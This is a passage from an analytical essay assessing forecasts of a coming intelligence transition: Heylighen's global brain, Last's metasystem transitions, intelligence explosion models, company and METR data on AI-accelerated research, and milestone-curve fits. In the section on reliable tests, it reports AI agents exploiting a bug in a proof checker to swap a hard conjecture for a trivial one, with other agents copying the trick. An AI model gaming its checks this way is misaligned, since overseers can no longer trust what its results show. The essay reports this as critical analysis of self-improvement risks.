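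A similar learning rule doesn't guarantee similar intelligence, however. Ant colonies also strengthen successful paths, yet Turchin considered them an evolutionary dead end. Ranking alone may not make the web much more intelligent either. Wikipedia is the better example for Heylighen because its contributors exchange ideas, which meets Turchin's condition that a new level must connect its units at their highest level.

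The neurons of one brain also live or die together, so they have little to gain from misleading each other, but people often do have something to gain from it. A network of people therefore needs protection against deception, and Heylighen's comparison with the brain doesn't show how to provide it.

Heylighen expected swarms of software agents to search the web on people's behalf. He thought they would need a formal system of categories, which the Semantic Web project was trying to build, to answer a request such as "all birds that do not fly". Language models now answer such requests from ordinary text. He correctly predicted the service but mistakenly thought it would require formal categories, much as Turchin was only partly right about machines and scientific language.

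### Where the control would come from

A metasystem needs control, but Heylighen wrote in 2007 that the Internet, though efficient at moving information, had grown too fast to develop good institutions, so users faced overload, confusion and crime. He expected the medium to first help people interact, then direct them, and "eventually control" them.

In a companion paper, *The Global Superorganism*, Heylighen (2007) proposed a mechanism. He described society as a living system with a metabolism and a nervous system, and treated the market as its distributed control system. A market does control people in the cybernetic sense. If copper becomes scarce, its price rises, users economize and mines produce more, although nobody directs them all. But markets have crossed continents for centuries. If they were enough to make society a metasystem, the transition would have happened long ago. To forecast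 it for the near future, Heylighen needs to say what else has to appear.

Better institutions are still needed. *Glossary of concepts related to Evolutionary Worldviews, Noosphere and Human Energy*, an undated text by Heylighen, De Bruycker and colleagues that cites work up to 2024, describes people as "continuously bombarded with disconnected snippets of information" and links this to anxiety and despair. Heylighen described the same overload in 2007, so by his own group's account, social friction has fallen slowly at best.

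### What a gain of 100 billion measures

Heylighen estimates that information transmission became about 100 billion times faster in 200 years. He assumes that a letter of 10,000 bytes, or 80,000 bits, took a month to deliver on horseback. A month is about 2.6 million seconds, so the rate was 0.03 bits per second. Multiplying this by 100 billion gives 3 billion bits per second, which agrees with the "billions" he reports for the best fibre-optic cables.

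The arithmetic is right, but he compares one letter with the full capacity of a cable that many people share. Equally reasonable comparisons give much smaller gains. The table assumes that a courier could carry 1,000 letters, a network delivers a message in a tenth of a second, and a person reads 250 words a minute.

| What is compared | By courier | By fibre | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One letter with a whole cable (Heylighen) | 0.03 bits per second | 3 billion bits per second | 100 billion |
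| A bag of 1,000 letters with a whole cable | 30 bits per second | 3 billion bits per second | 100 million |
| Delivery time of one letter | One month | 0.1 seconds | 26 million |
| Time until the recipient has read it | One month | 7 minutes | About 6,000 |

The last gain is the smallest because people read no faster than they did 200 years ago. All four numbers describe links between people, not how well people solve problems with what they receive, so a gain of 100 billion in transmission is almost no evidence of a gain in intelligence.

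Heylighen also read these speeds as evidence of growth much faster than exponential. He lists the telegraph, which came between the letter and the first data links of the 1960s, at 3 bits per second. If we date the letter to 1805 and the telegraph to 1845, speed first rose a hundredfold in 40 years, doubling every 6 years. It rose another hundredfold over the next 120 years, to 300 bits per second in 1965, doubling every 18 years. By 2007 a basic modem reached 60,000 bits per second, a doubling every 5.5 years, about the same as in the first period. Only the fastest cables give a doubling time of under 2 years. Most of the apparent acceleration therefore comes from switching from ordinary connections to the best available ones. A longer record would still show some acceleration, since letters had travelled at the speed of a horse for many centuries before 1805.

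### A transition around 2040

The four estimates behind Heylighen's date of about 2040, "give or take a decade or two", have different bases.

| Author | Basis | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Vinge | Growth of machine intelligence | 2005 to 2030 |
| Heinz von Foerster and colleagues | Hyperbolic growth of world population | 2026 |
| Ray Kurzweil | A collection of technological trends | 2045 |
| Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette | Population, economic and financial curves | 2052 ± 10 |

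The agreement between these dates is less impressive than it looks. A decade or two either side of 2040 spans 2020 to 2060. Vinge's dates are for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, while von Foerster's is the point where a fitted curve goes to infinity. Two of the estimates also draw on world population, so they aren't independent.

Heylighen notes that growth stopped following von Foerster's hyperbolic curve around 1962, as families became smaller, and he cites forecasts that population will level off by about 2100. But he suggests that hyperbolic growth has moved from the number of people to "human potential". He draws on a distinction in biology between organisms that have many short-lived offspring and those that have few and invest more in each. As life becomes safer, parents move towards the second strategy. In the model he borrows, more people invent more technology, which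 supports more people. This feedback could then continue through people who are healthier, better educated and more inventive.

Parents have moved in this direction, but it doesn't follow that human potential grows hyperbolically. The usual measures of human development can't keep doubling in ever shorter intervals. Schooling might double from 6 years to 12, but it can't go on to 24 and 48. Heylighen has replaced a variable that stopped fitting the curve with human potential, which he admits is hard to quantify and which nobody has measured. He suggests measuring the technological side through productivity. That would test his claim, because the percentage growth rate of productivity would have to keep rising.

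Heylighen warned readers not to take the dates literally. He considered them much less reliable and less important than the qualitative change, and he had little confidence in traditional quantitative extrapolation. He described his view as more cautious than Kurzweil's, but he still expected a momentous change, probably within his lifetime.

Heylighen also argued that a slowdown in one technology need not mean a slowdown overall. Each major innovation follows an S-curve and eventually saturates, but new ones start before the old ones finish, and each spreads faster than the last. A series of ever shorter S-curves could then add up to growth faster than exponential. He therefore doubted that innovation comes in regular long waves, since innovations overlap and some spread faster than others. Mobile phones, for instance, spread faster than the web in most countries although they appeared at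 about the same time. But this argument can explain almost any slowdown as the end of one curve before the next begins, so Heylighen would need to say how long a general slowdown must last before it counts against him.

If readers heed his warnings and drop the dates, the case for a near-term transition rests on the mechanism. Friction and stigmergy are reasons to expect more coordination, but they don't show how much coordination would create a new level or how long that would take.

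### Last's three human transitions

Cadell Last, at the Global Brain Institute of Heylighen's university in Brussels, identified three past metasystem transitions in human history and argued that a fourth may be starting (Last 2015, *Human Metasystem Transition (HMST) Theory*). In each transition, people used a new information medium to organize the use of a new energy source, and smaller groups came under a higher level of control.

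| New level | Energy source | Medium | People under one control system | Time it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bands and tribes | Hunted and cooked meat | Spoken language | 100 to 250, sometimes more | Hundreds of thousands of years or longer |
| Chiefdoms and kingdoms | Farming | Writing | 1,000 to 100 million | Thousands of years |
| Nation-states | Fossil fuels | Printing | Up to 1.5 billion | Centuries |
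| A global system (expected) | Solar and other renewables, perhaps nuclear | The Internet | 8 to 12 billion | This century |

In this theory, media and energy sources reinforce each other. Printing, for example, spread the technical knowledge needed to exploit coal, and the wealth from coal allowed more people to read. A later statement of the theory, the P2P Foundation's *Information-Energy Metasystem Model*, states that new control systems emerge and last only when a new medium gains stable access to an energy system.

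Last's own examples are hard to reconcile with this condition. He lists the Inca Empire among the large agricultural states, but the Incas kept records on knotted cords and had no writing in the usual sense. He could count the cords as a medium, but then the medium of the second transition would be any way of keeping records, and he notes that people recorded symbols tens of thousands of years before they farmed.

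The order of events is also uncertain. Last wrote that a new medium has always come before the "stabilization" of a new energy source. Farming began about 11,000 years ago, but the earliest known writing is about 5,000 years old. The claim holds only if farming remained unstable for its first 6,000 years, and Last gives no independent way to tell when an energy source has become stable.

Printing raises the opposite problem, because by Last's own dates East Asia had printing by 713 and movable type by 1041, some 700 years before the shift to fossil fuels began in England. Last replies that printing had much deeper effects in Europe and fully matured only with the industrial presses of the nineteenth century. But coal already powered factories by then, so the energy source came first if the comparison uses the date when printing matured.

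He also had a lot of freedom in choosing the cases. He doesn't list the telegraph, telephone, radio and television as separate media, and he treats coal, oil and gas as one energy source. Pairing six media (printing, the telegraph, the telephone, radio, television and the Internet) with four energy sources (coal, oil, hydroelectricity and nuclear power) gives 24 possible pairs, and a historian who already knows when nation-states arose can pick the one that fits. A stronger test would start with a full list of new media and energy sources and count how often a new level of control followed.

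The third new level is doubtful. Last describes kingdoms joining to form nation-states, which fits Germany and Italy. But many other nation-states formed when larger empires broke up, as Austria-Hungary did in 1918, and in those cases a higher level of control disappeared. The largest agricultural empires also had up to 100 million people, more than most nation-states have today.

Last's trend towards faster transitions is based on only three durations, and the third is unfinished. Historians also know recent centuries in more detail than the Stone Age, so recent change is easier to notice and date.

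Last can name a medium and an energy source for the fourth transition, but not the new control that, by his own definition, a metasystem transition depends on. He asks whether it will be the United Nations, closer cooperation between states as in the European Union, stronger local government, or a new structure based on AI and collective intelligence, and admits he has "more questions than answers". Stronger local government would move control in the opposite direction from closer cooperation between states, so a theory that allows for both hardly predicts the outcome.

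Last improves on Heylighen in one respect, by describing a transition as an S-shaped step from one level to the next, which doesn't require anything to become infinite. He also gives a rough deadline, because he expects new media and energy sources to challenge and perhaps replace nation-states this century. If the world runs on renewable energy and the Internet in 2100 and nation-states are still the highest level of control, that will be strong evidence against his forecast.

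### One superintelligent system or many connected ones

Heylighen (2012), in *A brain in a vat cannot break out*, replied to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had discussed an intelligence explosion in AI. Heylighen's argument has three steps:

1. Intelligence depends on a rich, constant exchange between senses, actions and the outside world.
2. A closed system, like a brain in a vat, has no such exchange and can't become superintelligent.
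3. Superhuman intelligence can therefore emerge only as a network of people, computers and other technologies.

The first two steps are a serious objection to a program meant to become superintelligent just by thinking. A closed program can't find out how a new drug works in patients, however quickly it reasons. But the third step doesn't follow, because a human being has a body and constant contact with the world and is still a single system. An AI with cameras, laboratory equipment and an Internet connection wouldn't be a brain in a vat either.

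Heylighen's conclusion also depends on the premise that no single system can gather and use as much experience as billions of people and their devices. That was easier to believe in 2012 than it is now, because a company can now run a great many copies of one model, each interacting with different people, and use records of those interactions to train the next version. Such a system is spread across the world, but one organization controls it.

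In *Return to Eden? Promises and Perils on the Road to an Omnipotent Global Intelligence* (2013), Heylighen again argued that the coming intelligence would reside in all people and artifacts connected through the Internet. He described its abilities as practical versions of divine attributes. It would know whatever people need to solve their problems, be available everywhere, supply any product or service at negligible cost, and aim at the greatest happiness for the greatest number. He thought trends at the time made this likely within a few decades.

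Heylighen also listed dangers on the way to a global brain. Failures could cascade through a highly connected world, "psychological parasites" could make people lose touch with reality, people could lose abilities through a passive life, and rapid change could cause a conservative backlash. He proposed precautions such as a "global immune system". In the abstract of a 2015 talk, he called the scenario "fundamentally optimistic" and offered it to counter gloomy predictions, including those about superintelligent robots.

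The claim that a global brain would be benevolent has the least support. Heylighen's mechanism favours arrangements that reduce conflict, but conflict can also fall because one side has won. A dictatorship that nobody dares to oppose may have very little open conflict, even though it doesn't aim at everyone's happiness. A distributed network may offer some protection because no single owner decides for everybody, but only while power in the network is distributed too.

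*Return to Eden?* appeared in a book on the singularity edited by Ben and Ted Goertzel. *Dialogue 11.1* (2015), a reply in the same book to a paper on the "benevolent Global Brain", accepts that such a future is plausible but finds no strong argument that it is likely. A single AI system might become superintelligent and dominant before a flourishing global brain forms. The disagreement is then partly about timing, because even if a global brain would eventually be more capable than any single machine, it has to develop before one gains control.

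One way to tell whether a network's intelligence is distributed or centralized is to remove a component and see how much ability the network loses. Suppose a network solves 100 problems. If it still solves 99 after losing any one member, its intelligence is distributed. If it solves only 20 after losing one company's AI system, most of the intelligence is in that system, even if billions of people are connected to it.

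### Language models in the global brain

Language models fit this view because they learn from text that millions of people wrote. Gregory Stock, who described humanity and its machines as one superorganism in his 1993 book *Metaman*, made this connection. In *Large Language Models*, Stock and Stock (2023) presented the models as channels through which individuals can draw on humanity's accumulated knowledge and creativity, and expected this to weaken the belief that thought belongs mainly to individuals.

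A language model resembles a mediator in Heylighen's sense. People leave traces as text, and training turns those traces into a tool that guides other people's work. But people who get answers from a model in private may never post their questions or corrections where others can see them. If many people do this, shared media such as Wikipedia and public forums receive fewer contributions, and the companies that run the models collect the traces instead.

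Heylighen's circle has continued to develop the general idea. *Evolution and Future of the Noosphere* (Heylighen, Stock and Beigi, 2024) discusses a "planetary brain" that might acquire properties like those of consciousness. "Noosphere", a word associated with the palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, means the layer of thought that surrounds the Earth. In their glossary, Heylighen and colleagues treat it as roughly the same as the global brain. They also compare public debate to conscious thought, and the algorithms that decide who sees which message to subconscious thought. If that comparison holds, only the companies that run the algorithms can inspect or correct much of the global brain's thinking.

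In her 2024 lectures at the University of Lisbon, the philosopher Susan Schneider, who does not belong to this circle, argued that many people are already becoming nodes in a global brain network (Schneider, 2024). She warned that AI services from different companies may organize themselves into larger systems that nobody understands and that the usual AI safety methods don't cover. Heylighen relies on self-organization to produce coordination that benefits everyone, but Schneider worries that it can just as well produce a system that nobody chose and nobody can correct, even if every AI service in it works as its makers intended.

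## The view that self-improving AI will make the jump

The best-known forecast of a jump in intelligence is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems keep designing better ones. It doesn't require a network of people.

### From Good to Kurzweil

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, published the argument in 1965. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in all intellectual activities, including designing machines. He thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once such a machine existed. In the passage that Vinge quotes, Good added that people would never need to make another invention, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

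Good starts from a machine that, by definition, already beats everyone at everything, so his argument doesn't show that people can build one. Even a machine that can always design a better one might not set off an explosion. If the first redesign adds 10 points of ability and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the machines improve forever but never gain more than 20 points in total.

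In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) calls the loop by its current name, recursive self-improvement, and applies the term even where people still do almost all the work. In that broad sense it is already happening, but the forecast depends on the much stronger claim that the loop will keep speeding itself up for a long time.

Vinge gave a reason to expect the jump to be fast. Like Turchin, he thought that people outpace natural selection, often by a factor of thousands, because they can try things out in their heads. He expected machines that ran such trials even faster to bring a change about as large as the one human thought brought.

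Of his four routes, Vinge thought amplifying human intelligence was probably much easier than building a mind from scratch, because the hardest problems are already solved in people. He saw the Internet as a combined tool of people and machines, and thought it might lead to the singularity "before anything else". He credited the "group mind" of Usenet, an early system of discussion groups, with keeping the computers of 1993 running. But measured gains since then have been much clearer in AI, and hardly anyone has measured whether the network as a whole has become more intelligent.

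Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 has about four years left. He was right that greater-than-human intelligence would not arrive before 2005. As of late November 2026 it still isn't driving progress, since people direct the research that AI speeds up. The levelling-off of computer hardware that he described as the alternative has not happened. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of how AI might develop beyond the human level, estimates that computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades.

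The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the argument with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He expected human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045, and he kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). Apart from a chart of evolutionary milestones, he bases his case on the exponential growth of computing, in which each generation of technology helps people build the next. In his version, people keep up with the machines by connecting their brains to them.

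Ord notes that Kurzweil thought a mathematical singularity unlikely and preferred a formula in which growth is faster than exponential but finite on every date. Kurzweil objected that infinite knowledge could hardly come "from a finite world". His date of 2045 is therefore not the point at which a fitted curve becomes infinite.

### A new level of control over thinking

Self-improving AI fits Turchin's functional definition quite well. Each step on his ladder lets something vary that external conditions had fixed. People can change what they think about and which methods they use, but they can hardly change the design of their brains. An AI system that redesigns AI systems would make the design of thinking variable too. Turchin placed culture above thinking, but culture changes only the models people think with.

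Genewein and colleagues make a similar distinction between improvement through code and designs, which they compare to genes, and improvement through data and tools that later systems reuse, which they compare to culture. A third kind comes from division of labour. People have advanced mostly through culture and division of labour, because human genes change slowly. AI systems could also quickly rewrite their own code and designs.

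Self-improving AI fits the structural definition badly, because one program that rewrites itself doesn't unite people or anything else. As long as people decide which experiments to run and which models to build, better AI adds no level of control above them.

It is also unclear what the "self" in self-improvement is, a question the writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) raises in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Genewein and colleagues answer that the word only means that the process acts on itself. But in today's AI companies that process includes thousands of employees, many chips and several models. If the whole organization is the "self", current self-improvement looks more like a small, centrally managed version of Heylighen's network than like Good's lone machine.

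### The feedback equation

Whether the loop speeds up depends on a race between more researchers and harder problems. Ord sets out the usual model, which starts from the work of the economist Charles Jones in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L the number of researchers and δ their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1. When it is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles their output, because some work is duplicated. The exponent β is above zero and reflects the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. If L stays the same, the percentage growth of A keeps falling.

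AI changes this because better software supplies more researchers. Let A be the efficiency with which AI software uses computing power, and C the amount of computing power. The number of AI researchers is then L = C × A. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives A the exponent 1 + λ − β. If C is constant, all the constants combine into a single k, and with s = λ − β the equation becomes:

dA/dt = k × A^(1+s)

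s is the gain from more AI researchers minus the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. Growth is hyperbolic if s is above zero and exponential if s is zero. If s is below zero, each doubling takes longer than the last.

Suppose λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, so that s = 0.2. When A doubles, having twice as many AI researchers multiplies the growth rate by 1.62, and the greater difficulty of finding new ideas multiplies it by 0.71. Growth is then 15 percent faster, so the next doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.75, then s = −0.25 and each doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes one year.

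| | s = 0.2 | s = 0 | s = −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd doubling | 0.87 years | 1 year | 1.19 years |
| 6th doubling | 0.50 years | 1 year | 2.38 years |
| 11th doubling | 0.25 years | 1 year | 5.66 years |
| First ten doublings together | 5.8 years | 10 years | 24.6 years |
| All doublings together | 7.7 years | No limit | No limit |

With s = 0.2, each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into about 7.7 times the length of the first (1 + 0.87 + 0.87² + … ≈ 7.7). In the slow case, A still grows a thousandfold in 25 years, and if the company also keeps adding computing power at a steady percentage rate, A eventually grows exponentially too.

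Although the threshold is sharp in theory, it is very hard to see in data. Growth has a pole with s = 0.02 and none with s = −0.02, but the first ten doublings take 9.4 years in the first case and 10.7 in the second. Ord concludes that rough measurements near the threshold can hardly show which way growth will go. He adds that no stretch of data can confirm or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the shape of the feedback.

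The equation also describes more labour, which isn't the same as more intelligence. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-level mind running very fast, from a mind of a better kind. He asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking, run at high speed, would add up to any human insight. Ord grants that the equation models an "efficiency explosion", but he treats it as something of a lower bound because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

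### Slow steps, scarce chips and real experiments

The equation treats improvement as continuous, but developers have to design, train and test each new model. Ord calls the time for one round of the loop the generation time, and he proves that growth can't reach infinity in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero.

If dA/dt = A² and A starts at 1, A becomes infinite after one unit of continuous time. If the same gain arrives in steps, one per unit of time, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million, but it is finite on every date. By Ord's theorem, a pole occurs only if the generation times add up to a finite total and A also rises beyond every limit, so even huge gains per round can't produce a pole if generation times shrink too slowly.

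Generation times vary a lot. AI can redesign the software around a model in seconds, while a new training method takes months and a new technique for printing chips can take decades. The fastest loops affect only a small part of what makes AI better, so Ord expects them to run out of improvements unless the slower ones keep up. He thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero.

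Ord considers it quite plausible that growth will start exponentially at the pace of human research, accelerate as AI takes over the work, continue exponentially at machine speed, and finally level off. This path has no singular date, but he warns that it could still be dangerous. If AI made research ten times faster and nothing else changed, each year would bring a decade of progress.

Computing power is a tighter limit than the number of researchers. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that sustaining Moore's law now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years, but a company could start 18 times as many copies of an AI researcher within hours if it took computing power from other tasks. But experiments need the same chips as the AI researchers. If a project takes 30 days of thinking and programming and 30 days of waiting for training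 runs, an AI system that did the thinking and programming instantly would only double the project's speed.

Buying more chips helps for a while. According to Genewein and colleagues, investment in AI hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year for a decade. Another decade at that rate would multiply spending by about 9,500, which the world economy could not pay for unless AI made it grow enormously.

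The need for experiments outside the computer imposes another limit. Alexander Lerchner, of the DeepMind team, suggests that AI trained mainly on human writing inherits human concepts and may be unable to form fundamentally new ones. His team doubts that a model trained only on science from before Newton could reason its way to general relativity. This is a thought experiment, so it isn't strong evidence. An AI system that ran its own laboratory might avoid the problem, but it would then improve only as fast as its experiments allowed.

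The loop also needs a reliable test of whether a new system is better. Genewein and colleagues describe a study in which AI agents had to prove mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. A self-improvement loop with a flawed test could likewise produce systems that are better only at passing the test.

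### Measurements of the loop so far

METR's time horizons, which have already outgrown the tasks available to measure them, depend heavily on the required success rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50 percent success, slightly less than METR's later estimate, but only 27 minutes at 80 percent. Ord points out that even an infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability only on the kinds of task in the test.

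The research organization Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimated that the top score on this index rose by about 15 points a year from April 2024, roughly 90 percent faster than before. Its September 2026 update gives a rate of 14 points a year since September 2024. Progress in public models therefore sped up around 2024 but has shown no clear change of pace since.

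Such results depend on the scale. Ord's example is chess, where programs have improved along a roughly straight line in Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength. Because Elo is a logarithmic scale, their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. "Twice as fast" therefore applies only to a particular index, and another reasonable index could give a different number.

Data from inside AI companies measure the self-improvement loop more directly. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude "led" under 1 percent of its AI research and development in February and 26 percent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, in which Claude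 leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to automating it fully by the end of that year. But the early growth doesn't show how high the share will go. If AI takes over the easy tasks first, the share could level off at 60 percent, for example, and the growth so far would look much the same.

Salvaggio cites Anthropic's claim that Claude wrote 80 percent of the code the company added to its software. This is weaker evidence, because writing code is only part of research and the rest may now take most of the time.

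OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has published more detailed figures in *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates how often its agents complete research tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

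These gains are large for seven months, but people remain central. If a project consists of five tasks in a row, each with an independent 46 percent chance of success, an agent that nobody corrects will finish it about 2 percent of the time. OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 percent of their team's computing power, which suggests that they value the agents highly, but less than most of that computing power.

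### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside study of the loop is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarizes the main estimates. On well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true factor could be from 1.3 to 3. On Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, the factor was 1.9 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

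METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but could not explain why it lasted. METR's best guess, which it considered very uncertain, was that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If the pace doubled, for example, it would have risen by only about 20 percent without AI.

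The estimate of twofold acceleration conflicts with what Anthropic had told the public a few months earlier. The company has set itself a threshold at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one, and in August it reported that it had not reached it. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version of that report stated this with less certainty, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low but considered it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold. The index's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to separate a factor of 1.9 from one of 2.1, and whether the pace is still rising matters more than that difference.

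Staff opinions are little help in judging how much AI speeds up development. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees who used the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and framing, and because people are bad at estimating such effects. A large gain for one person also doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount if everyone is waiting for the same chips.

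The biggest weakness is that outsiders can't check the result, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, who defended the removal by arguing that publishing what drives the speed-up would help others go faster. He accepted that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but found it hard to say by exactly how much.

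Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, as Salvaggio points out, so it had a financial reason to appear to be progressing quickly. But Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that METR takes no payment from AI companies, although it accepts free use of their models. In August, Anthropic had also publicly estimated a smaller acceleration than METR did.

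### What a doubling of the pace means

The feedback equation, in which the percentage growth rate is proportional to A^s, gives a rough check on whether self-sustaining growth could have caused the doubling. With s = 0.2, A has to grow 32-fold before the growth rate doubles. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that AI software becomes 3 to 6 times as efficient each year, so for the growth rate to double within a year, s would have to be about 0.4 to 0.6. A value that high is possible, but it would mean that ideas are getting harder to find only slowly compared with the gain from extra researchers.

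A simpler explanation is that AI's share of the research has been rising from almost nothing, whereas the equation assumes that AI already does all of it. This rise can speed up progress considerably, but only until there is little work left for AI to take over. This matches the accelerating phase in Ord's sequence, which ends in faster exponential growth. The pace of progress could therefore double again without growth becoming infinite in a finite time.

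People who expect rapid progress can fairly say that events have moved faster than many informed observers predicted. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz estimates that developments are several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superhuman. He writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times.

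Linch (2026) argues in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that the doubling understates what AI can do. AI speeds up research work but doesn't directly supply more chips or data, and research has steep diminishing returns. So to double overall progress, AI must have sped up the research work by far more than a factor of two.

This is probably right, but it also counts against an explosion. Suppose progress grows with the square root of research work. AI then had to quadruple the work to double the pace, and would have to quadruple it again, to 16 times the original amount, to double the pace a second time. Steeper diminishing returns would make the speed-up so far more impressive, but would also make the next one harder to achieve.

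Sceptics have a good argument in the public record. Mowshowitz himself concedes that someone who looks only at released models can see a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. The case for sustained acceleration depends heavily on three unreleased models. The technologist Ramez Naam published his sceptical essay, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), in September, before METR's findings appeared. Anyone who now dismisses those findings has to suppose that the three models are less capable than their scores suggest.

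That is plausible. METR warned that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify. Companies can train AI more easily on such tasks because a program can check the answers. A program can't check in the same way whether an AI has chosen a promising research question or noticed a flawed experiment, and progress on those skills could be much slower. METR also suspected that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the doubling is a return to normal.

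Evidence from the next year or two should distinguish between these explanations better than any further analysis of 2026. If AI assistance brought a one-off gain, Anthropic's pace should settle at about twice its old level. If the feedback is strong, the pace should keep rising without an equal rise in computing power, and the time between model generations should shrink. Ord recommends that governments consider requiring AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

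## The view that the acceleration is near its end

The forecasts of a global brain and of an intelligence explosion both depend on change continuing to accelerate for at least a few more decades. A third group of writers agrees that change has accelerated for billions of years, but thinks it has begun to slow down or soon will. Their main evidence comes from lists of milestones, such as the origin of life, the first stone tools and the industrial revolution.

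An author lists and dates what look like the most important events, or milestones, then measures the gap between each one and the next. The rate is one divided by the gap. If milestones fall in 1000, 1700 and 1900, the gaps are 700 and 200 years, so the rate has risen from one milestone per 700 years to one per 200. The author then fits a curve to the rates and extends it. The calculation uses only the dates, so it treats every milestone as equally important.

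### Three charts, two lists

Kurzweil's "Countdown to Singularity" charts (2005) plot how long ago each milestone occurred against the time until the next one. In some versions both scales are logarithmic, and the points lie close to a straight line from the first stars to the present. One of these versions uses dates from the forecaster Theodore Modis, who drew on thirteen sets of milestones in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002) to produce a single list running from the big bang to the Internet. Kurzweil left out the big bang, leaving 27 milestones.

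The physicist Alexander Panov compiled a separate list of 20 "biospheric revolutions" in Moscow at about the same time. The two lists look like this for the period since farming began:

| Modis | Panov |
|---|---|
| Agriculture, 9000 BC | Food production, 10,000 to 7000 BC |
| Wheel, writing, 2900 BC | Cities, states, writing, 4000 to 3000 BC |
| Democracy, Buddha, 440 BC | Empires, Socrates, Buddha, 800 to 500 BC |
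| Zero and decimals, fall of Rome, AD 560 | Start of the Middle Ages, AD 400 to 630 |
| Renaissance, printing, 1461 | Manufacture, printing, 1450 to 1550 |
| Industrial revolution, 1775 | Steam and electricity, 1830 to 1840 |
| Modern physics, cars, aeroplanes, 1900 | None |
| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy, 1950 | Information revolution, 1950 |
| Internet, human genome, 1995 | Collapse of the communist bloc, global information, 1991 |

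### Korotayev's formula

Andrey Korotayev, who applies mathematics to long-run history, re-analysed both lists in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*. He had many complaints about the choice and dating of the milestones, and only took the lists seriously after fitting a curve to them himself. For Modis's list, the best fit was

milestones per year = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

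where t is the calendar year. For Panov's list it was 1.886 / (2027 − t)^1.01. Both are practically simple hyperbolas, with singular dates of 2029 and 2027. R², the share of the variation that a curve reproduces, was 0.9989 for the first and 0.9991 for the second.

The formula gives about one milestone per century 200 years before the singular date, one per millennium 2,000 years before it, and one per billion years 2 billion years before it. This acceleration is hyperbolic, so Kurzweil was wrong to call it exponential. When both axes are logarithmic, a hyperbola approaching its singular date appears as a straight line, whereas an exponential curve bends.

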